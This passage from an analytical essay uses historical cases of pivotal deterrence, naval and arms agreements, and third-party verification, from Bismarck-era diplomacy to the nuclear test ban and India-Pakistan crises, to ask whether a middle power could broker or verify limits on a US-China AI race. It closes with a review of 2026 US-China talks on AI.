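On 5 June President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, Ismet Inonu, warning that NATO might not consider itself obliged to protect Turkey if an invasion of Cyprus drew in the Soviet Union. He also objected to any use of American-supplied weapons there. According to Time's *Cyprus*, Under Secretary of State George Ball then flew to Athens and Ankara and told both leaders that Washington was tired of preventing local wars at the last minute. Turkey called off the landing.

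The Greek side received different threats. The State Department's *The Acheson Mediation* shows that in June officials wanted Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus, to hear that the United States probably could not deter a Turkish intervention. On 1 July Johnson sent a stern letter to George Papandreou, the Greek prime minister, who was resisting real negotiations. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson that Papandreou would like the letter no more than Inonu had liked his.

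Washington threatened to abandon Turkey if it invaded and to leave the Greek side exposed if it refused to compromise. Both threats were believable because Greece and Turkey relied on American weapons and protection, and neither had an equally good alternative. The United States could also see Turkish troops gathering at the port of Iskenderun.

Johnson reassured Turkey as well. Later in June he received Inonu in Washington. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With the Prime Minister of Turkey* records that their talks proceeded from the "binding effects of existing treaties". That wording mattered to Inonu because the 1960 treaties gave Turkey its legal claim to intervene. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson then tried and failed to mediate a settlement. Turkish aircraft attacked Greek Cypriot forces in August, but Greece and Turkey did not go to war.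 In 1967 American mediation helped avert another invasion, and Greece withdrew thousands of troops from the island.

The threat to Turkey did lasting damage to its relations with the United States. *The Repercussions of Cyprus Issue on Turkish-American Relations (1958-1974)* (2015) describes Johnson's letter as the cause of a historic break between the two countries. *US President LB Johnson's Letter of 1964* explains that the letter also fed anti-American feeling after it became public in 1966. Turks had learned that their main ally might treat its promise of protection as conditional. A pivot that is also an ally can apparently restrain its partner by raising such doubts, but it may not be able to dispel them afterwards.

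In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup against Makarios, and Turkey invaded five days later despite American diplomats' efforts to prevent it. Greece withdrew from NATO's military command, and Congress cut off arms to Turkey. Balancing had postponed the invasion for ten years, but neither side used the time to settle the dispute. A ten-year delay in AI would be very valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer.

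### The opening to China and the agreements with Moscow

The United States came closest to pivotal deterrence in Kissinger's triangular diplomacy in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops clashed along their border. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. In September Elliot Richardson, a senior American official, said publicly that escalation into a major war would deeply concern Washington, but the United States did not promise to defend China. No Soviet attack followed, though nobody has shown that the American statement prevented one.

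The arms agreements came later:

- In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT.
- On 20 May 1971 they announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences together with some limits on offensive weapons.
- In July 1971 Kissinger went secretly to Beijing, and Nixon announced that he would visit China.
- In August 1971 Moscow invited Nixon to a summit.
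- In February 1972 Nixon visited China.
- On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

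Kissinger credited the opening to China with making Moscow more cooperative. The timing supports him. The Soviet government had been putting off a summit, but offered one within a month of Nixon's announcement that he would visit China. Moscow went ahead with the meeting even after Nixon mined North Vietnamese harbours in May 1972, and worry about American cooperation with China would have been a good reason not to cancel.

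But the SALT talks began 20 months before Kissinger's secret trip, and the main compromise came seven weeks before it. Moscow had other reasons to sign. The agreements recognised it as America's nuclear equal, and both countries could save money by limiting missile defences that might not work. Soviet leaders also wanted Western trade and West German acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. Kissinger's defenders can reply that signs of a thaw with China were visible by April 1971, when Beijing invited an American table tennis team. The opening probably brought the summit forward and made it harder to cancel, but there is little evidence that it created Soviet interest in arms control.

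The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It survived several changes in relations among the three powers, which suggests that it did not depend on Washington's position between Moscow and Beijing. An AI agreement that began under pressure from a pivot might similarly outlast that pressure if both rivals came to value the limits for their own sake.

### Britain in July 1914

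Before the First World War, Britain had understandings with France and Russia but no formal alliance with either against Germany. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, wanted to deter Germany without encouraging France. In April 1912 he wrote that Britain could not commit to fighting beside France in all circumstances and would not promise Germany that it would stay out. Zagare and Kilgour call this a straddle strategy.

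The policy made Britain nervous about even small gestures towards Germany. In 1907 the Foreign Office worried that a visit to Germany by the band of the Coldstream Guards would upset the French. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, quotes King Edward's view that the entente must be fragile if "such a trumpery point" could break it. In the spring of 1914 Grey approved secret naval talks with Russia, partly because he feared that the Russians would otherwise make a bargain with Germany. A spy in the Russian embassy told Berlin about the talks, and the news destroyed what little trust Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had in Grey.

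After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to attack Serbia with German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. On 9 July Grey told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would never side with an aggressor. He then tried to arrange mediation. On 29 July the British Cabinet, in one minister's words, "decided not to decide". Lichnowsky learned that he should not count on British neutrality, while France and Russia learned that Britain had no obligation to help them. The Cabinet did not reach a firm decision until 2 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August, after Germany invaded Belgium.

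Critics have blamed Grey's ambiguity ever since. David Lloyd George, a member of the 1914 Cabinet, later claimed a timely warning would have changed the outcome. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, thought an early declaration of solidarity with France and Russia might have prevented the war. Lord Lansdowne, Grey's predecessor, agreed an explicit statement might have done so, but conceded that the Cabinet would not have let Grey make one. Grey's mediation may also have misled Berlin. Mombauer cites historian Jörn Leonhard's view that Grey's willingness to negotiate encouraged German hopes of British neutrality, despite clear signals to the contrary from the Foreign Office.

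Crawford defends the policy. According to Knopf, Crawford shows that it did something to restrain France and Germany in the last days of the crisis, although other forces were stronger. Events on 30 July fit this reading. Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna to accept mediation after hearing Grey's warning, and France ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres from the border, partly so that Britain would not see it as the aggressor. Crawford blames the policy's failure on the allies that France and Germany already had. He also admits that Britain had no discernible effect on Russia or Austria-Hungary, since its small army could not help either on the eastern front.

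Zagare and Kilgour agree that Grey's policy was sensible but reject Crawford's explanation of its failure. Austria-Hungary could contribute little to a German war against France, so Germany would hardly have held back for lack of Austrian support. To prove his case, Crawford would need similar crises in which a straddle succeeded because one of the rivals lacked a strong ally. Grey's earlier successes are not clearly examples of this. When Germany backed down over Morocco in 1911, it was already allied with Austria-Hungary, and France was already allied with Russia.

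In the paper's account, Britain's straddle failed because Germany preferred a general war to backing down. The paper uses a three-player game, with Germany as challenger, France as protégé and Britain as defender, to show how a straddle can restrain a hesitant challenger but not a determined one. In its illustrative payoffs, a determined Germany values the status quo at 4, war at 1 and an immediate French concession at 10. If Britain abandons France, Germany gets 6 when France stays loyal to Britain and 8 when it breaks with Britain.

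Suppose that only a determined Germany would start the crisis, and that Britain is unsure whether an abandoned France would remain loyal. In equilibrium, Britain supports France half the time, and a France that stands firm is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal. When France stands firm, Germany gets 1 half the time and an average of 7 the other half, for an overall average of 4, the same as the status quo. But France sometimes concedes, which gives Germany 10, so Germany does better on average by making a demand than by leaving things alone.

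Guaranteed British support would have deterred Germany in this game, because Germany prefers the status quo to war. But Zagare and Kilgour doubt that Grey could have credibly promised it. Public opinion favoured neutrality until German troops entered Belgium, and many ministers initially opposed fighting. A pivot may therefore be ambiguous because its government is divided. If parliament in Seoul or The Hague could not agree on a cut-off, its foreign minister would be in much the same position as Grey.

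Mombauer goes further and argues that Britain's attitude made no difference in Berlin. The Germans did not know how divided the British Cabinet was and took the warning of 29 July at face value, but they went ahead anyway. They would have preferred British neutrality, but they thought they could win without it and feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. Zagare and Kilgour disagree with Mombauer about how far Bethmann Hollweg expected British intervention, and report that he was surprised when Britain went to war over Belgium. Either way, a clearer warning might well have failed. A power that sees its rival about to gain a permanent lead in AI could be as hard to deter as Germany was in 1914.

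### The Soviet Union in 1939

Hitler had more to fear from the Soviet Union in 1939 than from any other uncommitted power. On 31 March Britain promised to support Poland if Germany threatened Polish independence. Neither Britain nor France could easily send an army there, so both needed Soviet help to make the promise effective. In April the Soviet Union proposed an alliance with Britain and France. Military talks began on 12 August but stalled because Poland would not let the Red Army onto its territory.

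Germany offered the Soviet Union more, and on 23 August the two countries signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, Britain and France declared war two days later, and the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on 17 September. The pact had removed the threat of a large war on two fronts for Germany. Soviet grain and oil later helped Germany withstand the British blockade.

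Crawford's structural conditions were largely present here too. The Soviet Union was powerful enough to affect the outcome, and neither side could replace it with another great power in the east. But Stalin wanted territory and time to rearm, and he did not mind if the capitalist powers exhausted one another. His motives resembled those of Catherine the Great in Li and Morse's example. The comparable danger in AI is that a chip-supplying state promises to keep supplying a power just before that power makes a dash, because it offered the best terms.

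A Soviet alliance with Britain and France might not have stopped Hitler, who had ordered preparations in April for an attack on Poland. But he did respond to other states' commitments. On 25 August he postponed an invasion planned for the next day, after Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland and Italy said it was not ready to fight. Although he still attacked a week later, his hesitation suggests that the Soviet choice made the war easier to start.

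The pact gave the Soviet Union less than two years of safety. Soviet neutrality was valuable to Germany while France was a rival, but Germany defeated France and then attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941.

### Washington, 1921–22

Britain both changed sides and signed an arms agreement at the Washington Conference. It had been allied with Japan since 1902, and the alliance was due for renewal in 1921. After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building large fleets, and American naval planners worried about facing the British and Japanese navies together. Canada wanted Britain to drop the alliance for the sake of relations with the United States, while Australia wanted to keep it.

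The conference opened on 12 November 1921 with an American proposal to scrap dozens of warships and fix the relative sizes of the main fleets. On 13 December Britain, the United States, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, which replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with a promise to consult one another. Two days later Japan accepted a lower battleship ratio than it had wanted. All five naval powers signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these limits for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

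| Power | Tonnage limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Under these limits, the British and Japanese fleets together would have had 60 per cent more tonnage than the American fleet, so the United States could accept equality with Britain more easily once Britain was no longer Japan's ally. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American code-breakers were also reading Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the United States knew how far Japan would compromise.

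Britain removed an obstacle to an agreement by giving up its commitment to one side. This was not pivotal deterrence, because Britain did not threaten to support whichever power showed restraint. It did this openly, when the alliance was due for renewal, and brought its former ally into the new arrangement. Research on reputation suggests that such an exit should do less damage than a broken promise. A middle power with close ties to one AI rival might have to loosen them before the other rival would accept limits, although it could lose protection by doing so.

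The naval treaty limited battleships for nearly 15 years. But it did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers or submarines, and the powers competed in building cruisers until another treaty in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower ratio, and some saw the end of the alliance as a betrayal by Britain. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The loss of the alliance may have weakened British influence in Tokyo, but the army and domestic politics probably did more to turn Japan against the treaties.

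### London, 1935

Britain's second naval bargain helped a government that had just broken its commitments. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany only a small fleet and no submarines. In March 1935 Hitler announced that he would reintroduce conscription, which the treaty also prohibited. From 11 to 14 April Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and agreed to oppose unilateral breaches of treaties.

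In May Hitler publicly offered to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Negotiations opened in London on 4 June, and the two governments signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement on 18 June. The agreement allowed Germany to build up to 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. For submarines the limit was 45 per cent, and Germany could later claim equality. Britain had told the French about the offer but signed over their objections.

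British leaders had a reasonable case for the agreement. Germany was going to rearm anyway, Japan was already a threat in Asia, and a known limit seemed better than an open race. But Germany's navy was so far below 35 per cent of Britain's that the limit did little to slow its shipbuilding. The limit also allowed Germany slightly more capital ship tonnage than France, which the Washington ratios held to one third of the British total. France saw Britain approve a breach of the Treaty of Versailles two months after Britain had promised to oppose such breaches.

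The naval agreement damaged the Stresa front, but it was not the only cause of the front's collapse. Mussolini was already preparing to conquer Ethiopia, and Italy invaded in October. The quarrel over sanctions then did more to separate Italy from Britain and France than the agreement did. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after Britain's promise to Poland had made it less useful to him.

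Britain knew who had broken the rules in 1935, but it chose to protect its own interests through a private bargain with the offender. If a middle power negotiated separate AI limits with a power that had just made a dash, the limits might be useful, but the deal could still persuade the middle power's partners that it would not stand with them next time.

### Did Britain hold the balance for centuries?

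Britain appears in three of these cases and is Morgenthau's main example of a state that held the balance. The traditional claim is that it supported weaker coalitions against Spain, then France, then Germany. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, gave a famous version of this claim in a 1907 memorandum, which Classics of Strategy describes as an attempt to state the fundamental principles of British policy. Britain fought Louis XIV and Napoleon as part of large coalitions, which supports the idea that it balanced against strong continental powers. But in those wars it was usually a committed enemy of France rather than an uncommitted pivot.

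Critics point out that Britain often did not balance. It stayed neutral in 1866 and in 1870–71, when Prussia defeated Austria and then France and created the strongest state on the continent. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought British leaders in this period had stopped worrying about the European balance and assumed it would adjust itself. Lord Salisbury, who led several governments late in the century, described his policy as floating lazily downstream with an occasional push from a diplomatic boathook.

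Historians also dispute why Britain chose its partners before 1914. Mombauer reports Andreas Rose's argument that Britain was not solely trying to preserve the balance of power. Even Crowe admitted that France and Russia together against Britain frightened him more than Germany did. A country that fears losing dangerous partners has a reason to side with them whether or not they are weaker. At sea, Britain wanted to remain the strongest power rather than maintain a balance. The people who made these decisions had varied reasons, though later writers could fit many of the decisions into a single tradition of balancing.

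### What a handful of cases can show

The following table summarises the seven cases.

| Case | Could the pivot change the outcome? | Did the rivals have other allies? | Could it see the first move? | Its position | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1875–78 | Yes | Few good ones | Yes | Ambiguous, with a clear limit | The league collapsed, but a new one followed in 1881 |
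| United States over Cyprus, 1964–67 | Yes | Few good ones | Yes | Ambiguous | No settlement, and a Turkish invasion in 1974 |
| United States, China and the Soviet Union, 1969–72 | Yes | Few good ones | Mostly | Ambiguous | The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002 |
| Britain, 1914 | In the west, but not quickly | Yes | Partly | Ambiguous | General war |
| Soviet Union, 1939 | Probably | None of equal weight in the east | Yes | Open to offers, then clear | Germany broke the pact in 1941 |
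| Britain at Washington, 1921–22 | Yes | Few good ones | Yes, for large ships | Clear | Battleship limits lasted until 1936 |
| Britain and Germany, 1935 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Clear to Germany, inconsistent to France | Germany renounced the agreement in 1939 |

These cases are a poor guide to how often balancing succeeds, because historians remember dramatic crises and theorists choose those that illustrate their ideas. Even if Crawford had picked his cases at random, two successes in four would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

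Success is also hard to recognise. Zagare and Kilgour note that other scholars classify the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 as successes for deterrence because Germany backed down. They could equally count as failures, because deterrence did not prevent the crises from starting. When no crisis occurs, the pivot may have deterred one, or neither rival may have wanted one.

A single failure also doesn't prove that a policy was bad. A policy that prevents war in 90 per cent of crises has about a 48 per cent chance of preventing it in seven crises in a row. Grey's policy may have been sensible in each crisis and still likely to fail eventually. That would be little comfort in an AI race if one failed attempt to stop a dash let the winner dominate everyone else.

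The comparison lends some support to Crawford's point about other allies, since the rivals had few good alternatives to the pivot in the three cases that supporters of balancing usually count as successes. But being hard to replace gave a pivot influence without making it want peace. The Soviet Union was just as hard to replace in 1939, and its leaders used their position to profit from a war.

Ambiguity is less clearly linked to success. Johnson and Bismarck used it successfully, but Grey used it and failed, and Bismarck's later league followed a clear defensive promise. The most durable arms agreements limited things the parties could count, such as battleships and missile silos, and outlasted most of the political arrangements around them.

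Each of these pivots was a great power with a large army or navy, so a rival that ignored it risked war. Middle powers such as South Korea or the Netherlands would have to rely on withholding goods, and no pivot in the seven cases relied on that threat alone. In almost all seven cases, the pivot could also see armies gathering or ships being built, while a pivot in AI would often be unable to observe a rival's progress so directly.

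## Whether a third party can verify an agreement and still switch sides

A state between two AI powers would usually need their permission to see what their developers were doing, whereas Bismarck could count the regiments his neighbours mobilised. The state might get that permission by offering to carry messages, certify safety tests or inspect data centres. Each rival would then rely on its reports about the other, and a state that may change sides has reasons to distort what it reports. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has built two models of when rivals should believe a go-between.

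### Why a friend can advise retreat

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) begins with a failed mediation. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if he thought the British were bluffing.

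In Kydd's model, one side is satisfied with the status quo, and the other may or may not be willing to fight to change it. The satisfied side can offer a concession but does not know how large it needs to be. A mediator with some information about the other side's resolve advises the satisfied side, which then makes an offer that the other side accepts or fights over. Talking privately to the mediator does not help the two sides, because each would exaggerate its resolve to the mediator just as it does to its opponent. The mediator therefore needs its own sources, such as an intelligence service.

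Suppose the United States is ahead in AI and is deciding how far to slow a project so that China does not sabotage it. In Kydd's illustrative numbers, a mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. If the mediator reports that China probably will not fight, and Washington believes it, Washington offers little and the chance of conflict is 20 per cent. If the mediator has the same information but falsely reports that China probably will fight, Washington offers more and the chance drops to about 3 per cent. A mediator that cares only about peace would therefore always report that China probably will fight, so Washington would learn nothing from the report.

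A mediator that shares Washington's interests also dislikes American concessions, so it will recommend one only when it thinks the danger is real. But a slight bias is not enough. Under the numbers above, a mediator that would lose as much from a conflict as the United States would must care at least 78 per cent as much as Washington does about the terms, or at least 39 per cent as much if it would lose half as much. A mediator can also be too biased, in which case it would hide real dangers to prevent a concession.

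South Korea could warn Washington to slow down and perhaps be convincing, but Beijing would need to hear that advice from one of its own friends. A pivotal actor that keeps both powers unsure which side it favors is badly placed to tell either of them to give way.

Kydd's example of success is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999 while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed them because Russia was on Serbia's side, but he also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia still was, or that the invasion threat mattered much. Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988 offers some statistical support, since challengers did worse when the mediator was their own ally. But many of those mediators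 were great powers that could reward or punish an ally, so the information they gave may not have been the reason.

### When a go-between can build trust

Two rivals may both want an agreement and still stay out of it because each suspects the other of planning to cheat. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) models this problem. Each side can cooperate or defect. A trustworthy side would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, as in the trust dilemma, and an untrustworthy side would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither side knows which type the other is. A mediator has imperfect information about both, perhaps from their past conduct, and tells each privately whether the other seems trustworthy. Both sides then choose at the same time.

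If the third party will never deal with the two sides again, they should believe it only if it would rather have no deal than see either side exploit the other. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the United States will limit its training runs only if a third party vouches for China. The third party assigns a value of 1 to an agreement that both countries keep and 0 to no agreement. It has learned whether the probability that China would comply is 90 or 40 per cent. The table shows the value to the third party of vouching for China in each case, depending on how it views China cheating.

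| Value of Chinese cheating to the third party | Vouching at 90 per cent | Vouching at 40 per cent | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (it favours China) | 0.95 | 0.70 | Always vouches |
| 0 (it only wants a deal) | 0.90 | 0.40 | Always vouches |
| −2 (it dislikes cheating) | 0.70 | −0.80 | Vouches only at 90 per cent |
| −20 (it dreads cheating) | −1.10 | −11.60 | Never vouches |

Washington learns something only from a third party that dislikes Chinese cheating but does not dread it. To be useful to Beijing as well, the third party would have to feel much the same about American cheating. Kydd (2006), the published version of the work, gives three conditions for a trustworthy go-between in a single encounter. It must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not find conflict too costly. The last condition matters because a government terrified of war between the superpowers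 would vouch for almost anyone.

A mediator that expects more work has a further reason to be honest, though this can offset only a limited amount of bias. In Kydd's repeated version, the parties never again hire a mediator that has vouched for a cheat. Suppose the third party only wants a deal, but future work is worth 1 to it, as much as one successful agreement. Vouching at 40 per cent is then worth 0.4 for the deal plus 0.4 for future work, while warning Washington is worth 1, so it gives the warning. If it favours China as in the table, vouching is worth 1.1 and it lies again. It would be honest if future work were worth more than about 1.17.

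Kydd thinks President Clinton, mediating between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, had much to gain from a deal and little prospect of another chance like it. A verifier in the last months before superintelligence might see its own position similarly. It would then have less reason to protect its reputation at the time when a false assurance would do the most harm.

### Which model fits an AI agreement

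An agreement to limit AI development mainly raises the problem of trust. Each power needs to know whether the other will secretly keep racing, and Fudenberg and Koh showed with their model that such secrecy can make it impossible to keep pace with safety research. The 2003 model suits a crisis in which one power has to give way, for instance by pausing a project that its rival is threatening to attack. In such a crisis, a friend of the threatened power is the better messenger, while a state that wants neither power to win is better at vouching for compliance with an agreement.

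Kydd's conditions do not rule out a state that can still switch sides as a verifier. A middle power that fears domination by either superpower would prefer an open race to an agreement under which one of them raced in secret. This preference makes it more credible than a firm ally. An ally of the United States can be honest with Washington about China, but has a motive to falsely reassure Beijing about the United States.

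A third party would lose its credibility as a verifier if its support were for sale, because a state known to take the best offer could also sell a favourable report. Even an honest third party faces a conflict of interest if it has promised to stop supplying whichever power cheats, since reporting a breach would lose it a major customer. Its accusations would be convincing because they go against its own interest, but for the same reason others would doubt its assurances that all was well. It could reduce the conflict by putting its inspectors under an independent agency or by leaving the verdict to an international body.

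The two powers might also use several inspectors, so that they wouldn't need to find a single state that both trusted. On Kydd's logic, Washington could believe a British or South Korean inspector about Chinese data centres, and Beijing could believe a Russian or Pakistani one about American data centres. But each power would have to admit its rival's friends to its most sensitive sites, and some of those friends may not have enough experts.

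Both models assume that the go-between offers only statements. If a third party instead supplied instrument readings or records that both powers could check for themselves, the powers would need to trust its motives less.

### Influence through certification

Ha-Chi Tran argues that AI creates a demand for outside judges. According to Tran, even someone with access to all of a model's parameters may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Image classifiers have mistaken huskies for wolves because there was snow in the picture. Methods for explaining such decisions are applied afterward and sometimes contradict one another. Developers and governments also keep their systems secret to stay ahead of competitors.

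Regulators therefore tend to check procedures. They ask for tests, audits, documentation and incident reports, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without requiring a full explanation of how a medicine works. Tran infers that a state with technical skill and a reputation for sound procedures can gain influence over AI without building the most powerful systems. Tran describes three strategies and illustrates each with a case.

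South Korea delays and hedges. Besides the waivers for its factories in China, it obtained top-tier access under an American AI export framework in early 2025. The access brought little benefit, because Washington announced that May that it would rescind the framework. South Korea also planned a 100-trillion-won growth fund, partly to support its own AI models, and passed a law that sets safety duties for high-impact systems.

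Singapore chooses its partners issue by issue, which Tran calls selective alignment. Undersea cables and large data centres make it a regional hub. Industry groups have used its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, as a template, and the framework's audits let companies show they are reliable without revealing how their systems work. Singapore can change partners more easily than South Korea because rules and software are simpler to adapt than chip factories. It comes closest to a state that could certify systems for both rivals and still be free to choose its partners.

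Tran calls India's strategy normative intermediation. When India hosted the G20 summit of major economies in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. Tran reports that similar language appeared in later international negotiations.

The cases provide more evidence of what the three countries gained than of what they changed in Washington or Beijing. The Korean waivers are the best evidence of an effect on a superpower, since the American government made an exception to its policy. But the exception protected two companies' factories and did not alter how either power developed AI. The superpowers gave up very little by adopting India's vocabulary. No American or Chinese developer in these cases opened a frontier model to a Singaporean auditor, or delayed one because of an Indian or Korean test.

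Tran does not claim otherwise. The paper disclaims a full causal theory and treats its three cases as a first exploration.

*Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the November 2026 rule against remote Chinese use of American chips requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. If this is right, Washington did not rely on Singapore's own checks, despite Singapore's good reputation as a regulator and its membership of the American-led supply-chain group.

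Certifying a product also differs from verifying an arms agreement. A company seeking a certificate wants customers to trust the system it submits, but a government that meant to cheat would submit a harmless system and train the dangerous one elsewhere. Drug regulators can ban a medicine that has not passed its trials, but Singapore has no such power over a laboratory in California or Beijing.

### Neutral states and the nuclear test ban

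Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests, because a country might disguise an underground explosion as an earthquake. In April 1962, eight neutral and non-aligned members of the disarmament committee in Geneva, including Sweden and India, proposed an international commission of scientists to collect seismic records and examine suspicious events. They left it unclear whether a country would have to admit inspectors. Both superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, but the Soviet Union thought it made inspection voluntary, while the United States thought inspection would be compulsory. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned all tests except underground ones, and each side used its own instruments to check compliance.

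Neutral states had more success with technical work. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva committee set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Swedes chaired it, and its scientific secretary came from Norway, a NATO member. The experts designed a worldwide network of monitoring stations and ran large trials of it starting in 1984, but they did not negotiate a ban or accuse anyone of breaking one. Their last trial, which began in 1995, became the basis of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network operates and has detected North Korea's tests.

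The treaty gives all its members access to the data and leaves each government to judge whether an explosion was a nuclear test, so the superpowers could accept a Swedish-led design without having to accept Sweden's judgment about any particular explosion.

In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, known as the Six-Nation Initiative, called on the nuclear powers to stop testing. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in August 1985, and the six offered to help verify a halt by both superpowers. At a meeting in Mexico a year later, they proposed to put monitoring stations at Soviet and American test sites. Moscow welcomed the offer, but the Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing, declined it.

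The superpowers then settled the matter between themselves, using American and Soviet inspectors. In 1988 each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and by 1990 they had agreed on detailed rules for verifying limits on the size of underground tests. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986 by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

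India was among the eight states of 1962 and the six of 1984, but in 1996 it blocked agreement on the test-ban treaty in Geneva, and two years later it tested nuclear weapons. The monitoring network kept working after India changed course because it had many other stations and didn't depend on any one country's data. An AI agreement could be protected against a verifier's change of course in the same way, by having several states run the same tests.

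Neutral scientists could study an underground explosion without entering the country responsible, because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, since a training run sends out no comparable signal and much of the evidence lies inside the data centre. Neutral states could still design common tests for dangerous abilities, but the two powers might again reserve intrusive inspections for themselves.

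### Washington between India and Pakistan

The United States has carried messages between India and Pakistan while remaining free to turn against either. Yusuf's *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* applies his theory of brokered bargaining to three crises between the two countries after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Both countries courted Washington, which could tip a crisis against either of them, and Washington used rewards and threats to stop the fighting from spreading.

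In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied positions near Kargil in Indian-held Kashmir. The United States and other powers threatened Pakistan with isolation and economic harm unless it withdrew. India fought back but limited its operations to keep foreign goodwill. In 2001–02 both armies mobilised, and the United States pressed both countries. It guaranteed Pakistan's promises to act against anti-Indian terrorists and issued travel warnings that hurt the Indian economy. After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, it pressed Pakistan to act against the suspected militants but did not fully back India, for fear of encouraging a strike.

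None of the crises became a major war. Yusuf credits the three-way bargaining with much of the rivals' restraint, but we can't tell from three cases how they would have behaved alone. He also describes several near misses. In 2002, American satellite images showed Indian forces in position to attack, and hurried diplomacy held them back. Later in the same crisis, Washington did not know that India was planning an all-out offensive, which might have crossed Pakistan's threshold for using nuclear weapons. During the Mumbai crisis, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister could have started a war.

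The prospect of a mediator also helped cause crises. Pakistan began the Kargil crisis partly because it wrongly expected outside support, and India made a similar mistake in 2001–02. An AI power might likewise take more risks if it expected a third party to step in before a crisis escalated.

A review in South Asian Voices points out that a credible broker sometimes has to withhold information from one rival or both. This can help a mediator calm a crisis over a few days, but an inspector known to leave things out cannot reassure anyone. The review also criticizes Yusuf for neglecting what happens when a rival refuses to trust the messenger, a problem it predicted would matter more as relations between Pakistan and the United States worsened.

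Washington could combine the roles because it was far stronger than India or Pakistan, both wanted its favour, and its own satellites let it see troop movements without their consent. A middle power in an AI crisis would be weaker than both rivals and would depend on them for most of what it knew. The South Asian cases are therefore much better evidence that a powerful broker with independent intelligence could combine the roles than that South Korea or Singapore could.

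### What direct talks produced in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without a broker. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a technology dialogue alongside the emergency channel for AI incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined the plans on 10 November. The two governments would exchange views on how to evaluate advanced models before release and keep AI under human control.

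Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the state-owned Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough.

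The meeting did not end the dispute over chips. Washington had issued its rule on remote access three days earlier, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or export controls and could help build trust between the two sides. On AI, they had so far produced a plan for regular talks, an incident channel not known to be working, and a shared phrase about human control. Neither had accepted inspections or a limit on training.

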